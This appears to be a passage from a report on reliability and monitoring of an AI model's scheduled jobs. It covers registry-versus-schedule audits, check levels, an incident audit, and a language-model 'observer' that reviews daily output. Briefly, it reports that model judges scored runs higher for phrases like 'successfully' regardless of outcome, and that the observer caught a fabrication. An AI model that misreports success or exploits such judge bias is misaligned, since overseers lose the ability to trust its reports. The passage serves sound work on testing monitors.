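A job that never starts has no progress to measure. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes a new analysis job that had been built and was listed as active in the assistant's registry of jobs, but nobody had run the command that would add it to the computer's schedule. The job missed two evening runs, and the user noticed after 48 hours.

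Several small faults helped to hide the omission. A pre-release check looked for only one of two warnings about mismatched schedules. The tool that edited the schedule did not confirm that the operating system had accepted its changes. The job also left no log, because it had never run.

The assistant's audit now looks for such omissions in three steps:

1. It reads the registry to find which jobs should run.
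2. It reads the operating system's schedule to find which jobs will run.
3. It compares the two lists and reports any job missing from the schedule.

In the first week, both lists contained 36 jobs, and the comparison raised no false alarms. Similar comparisons showed that only two of seven model providers were active, because the other five lacked access keys, and that three of 14 sources were missing from an index.

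The comparison has to cover details such as run times as well as job names. In April 2026, a digest of research papers woke Wu at 4 a.m. The registry listed the digest job for 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., but the schedule still contained an old instruction to run it every three hours. The existing checks had confirmed only that the job was in the schedule.

A job may run on time without achieving anything. The next day, a user reported receiving no notifications about new papers for three days. Three jobs had started without their settings and used a placeholder phone number, but all 692 unit tests passed. Wu now distinguishes three levels of checks: whether something exists in the code or configuration, whether it works in the live environment, and whether it has the intended effect. Critical rules need checks on at least two of these levels.

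### An audit of 15 incidents

To find out how well these checks worked, Wu compared them with the first 15 incidents in the study:

| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The checks in place beforehand could have fully caught the fault | 0 |
| They could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| Nobody had conceived of that kind of fault | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards would block at least half of a recurrence | 13 |

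Wu concludes that an audit prevents old failures from returning but does not predict new ones. A check compares the system with an expectation somebody has written down. If nobody has considered that a job might exist but be missing from the schedule, running the existing checks more often won't reveal such a job.

This argument is more convincing than the count of zero, because the study leaves out faults that a check stopped in time, as well as those that unit tests caught. Even without this problem, zero out of 15 would be consistent with a true prevention rate of up to about 18%. There is also reason to be cautious about the count of 13, because the operators were judging checks they had written themselves and had only weeks to see whether the faults returned.

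*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of test on another system. The test suite caught every injected fault it was built to catch, but missed 25% of the small changes made to the code that decides whether an agent may act. Some of those changes may have been harmless.

Operators can find some missing checks by having a program compare a list of what should be monitored with the code of all the checks. In April 2026, Wu did this with a list of jobs and found 26 active jobs that no check mentioned. This method misses anything that isn't on the list, and a check that mentions a job may still test nothing important about it.

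Wu also ran 16 destructive scenarios against the assistant's code, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The guards caught all 16 only after he added more guards, so the final score is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar fault.

### Review by a model and by a person

A reader can notice problems that no rule describes. Wu gave part of the reading to an "observer", a language model that criticizes each day's messages the next day. It found a fabrication and other real problems, including two bugs in itself: a wrong file path and a text-sampling fault that made it falsely report that a message had been cut off.

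Wu does not report how many problems the observer missed or how often it raised false alarms. He cites research in which strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time about the quality of open-ended answers. But judging an answer's quality is different from knowing whether a refund is in the database. In the customer-service tests described earlier, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for runs that contained phrases such as "successfully", regardless of the outcome. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

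A model reviewer needs to be tested with deliberate faults, like any other monitoring check. An operator could add a few known false reports to a test copy of the day's output and count how many the reviewer flags. With access to the database records as well as the messages, the reviewer could check claims that can't be verified from the messages alone.

Wu uses the weekly half-hour of reading described earlier to consider whether there are too many alerts, whether messages arrive late, whether they contain enough information and whether the answers are good. He doesn't code during this time, which keeps him from turning to the first bug he finds. The reading takes about 26 hours a year. It is too slow for urgent failures, and a person can miss a plausible but wrong number as easily as a model can.

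### Safeguards that cause failures

Every safeguard is another part that can break or interact badly with existing parts. A system with 40 parts has 780 possible pairs, and adding one part creates 40 more. In Wu's 60-day backup failure, for example, each part worked as designed, but the combination failed.

The audit, which compared job lists to prevent schedule errors, caused incidents of its own. After a week without discrepancies, Wu began to let it add missing jobs to the schedule, starting with a dry run that only displayed the changes it would make. Once the changes were real, a mismatch in how the system wrote job entries led the audit to create a duplicate in three separate incidents.

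Wu responded with a rule that an audit may observe the system but never change it. A read-only audit can still give false reassurance, but it can't damage the schedule. However, someone then has to make the repair by hand, and a forgotten manual step was the original problem. A separate program could make the change after a person approves it, and the audit could then confirm the result.

Wu also adopted a rule he calls the "Sunset Law". Before adding a mechanism, he tries to remove an equivalent one, and he keeps each piece of information in only one place. For example, if a registry and a schedule list the same jobs, generating one from the other prevents separate edits. In the five weeks after he adopted the rule, incidents became less frequent while development continued at the same pace, though he cautions that other changes may explain the decline.

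The rule of removing duplicates needs care when applied to alarms. Two hand-edited copies of a job list can contradict each other, so removing one makes the system safer. A second alarm route may look just as redundant while the first one works, but it is needed when the first one fails.
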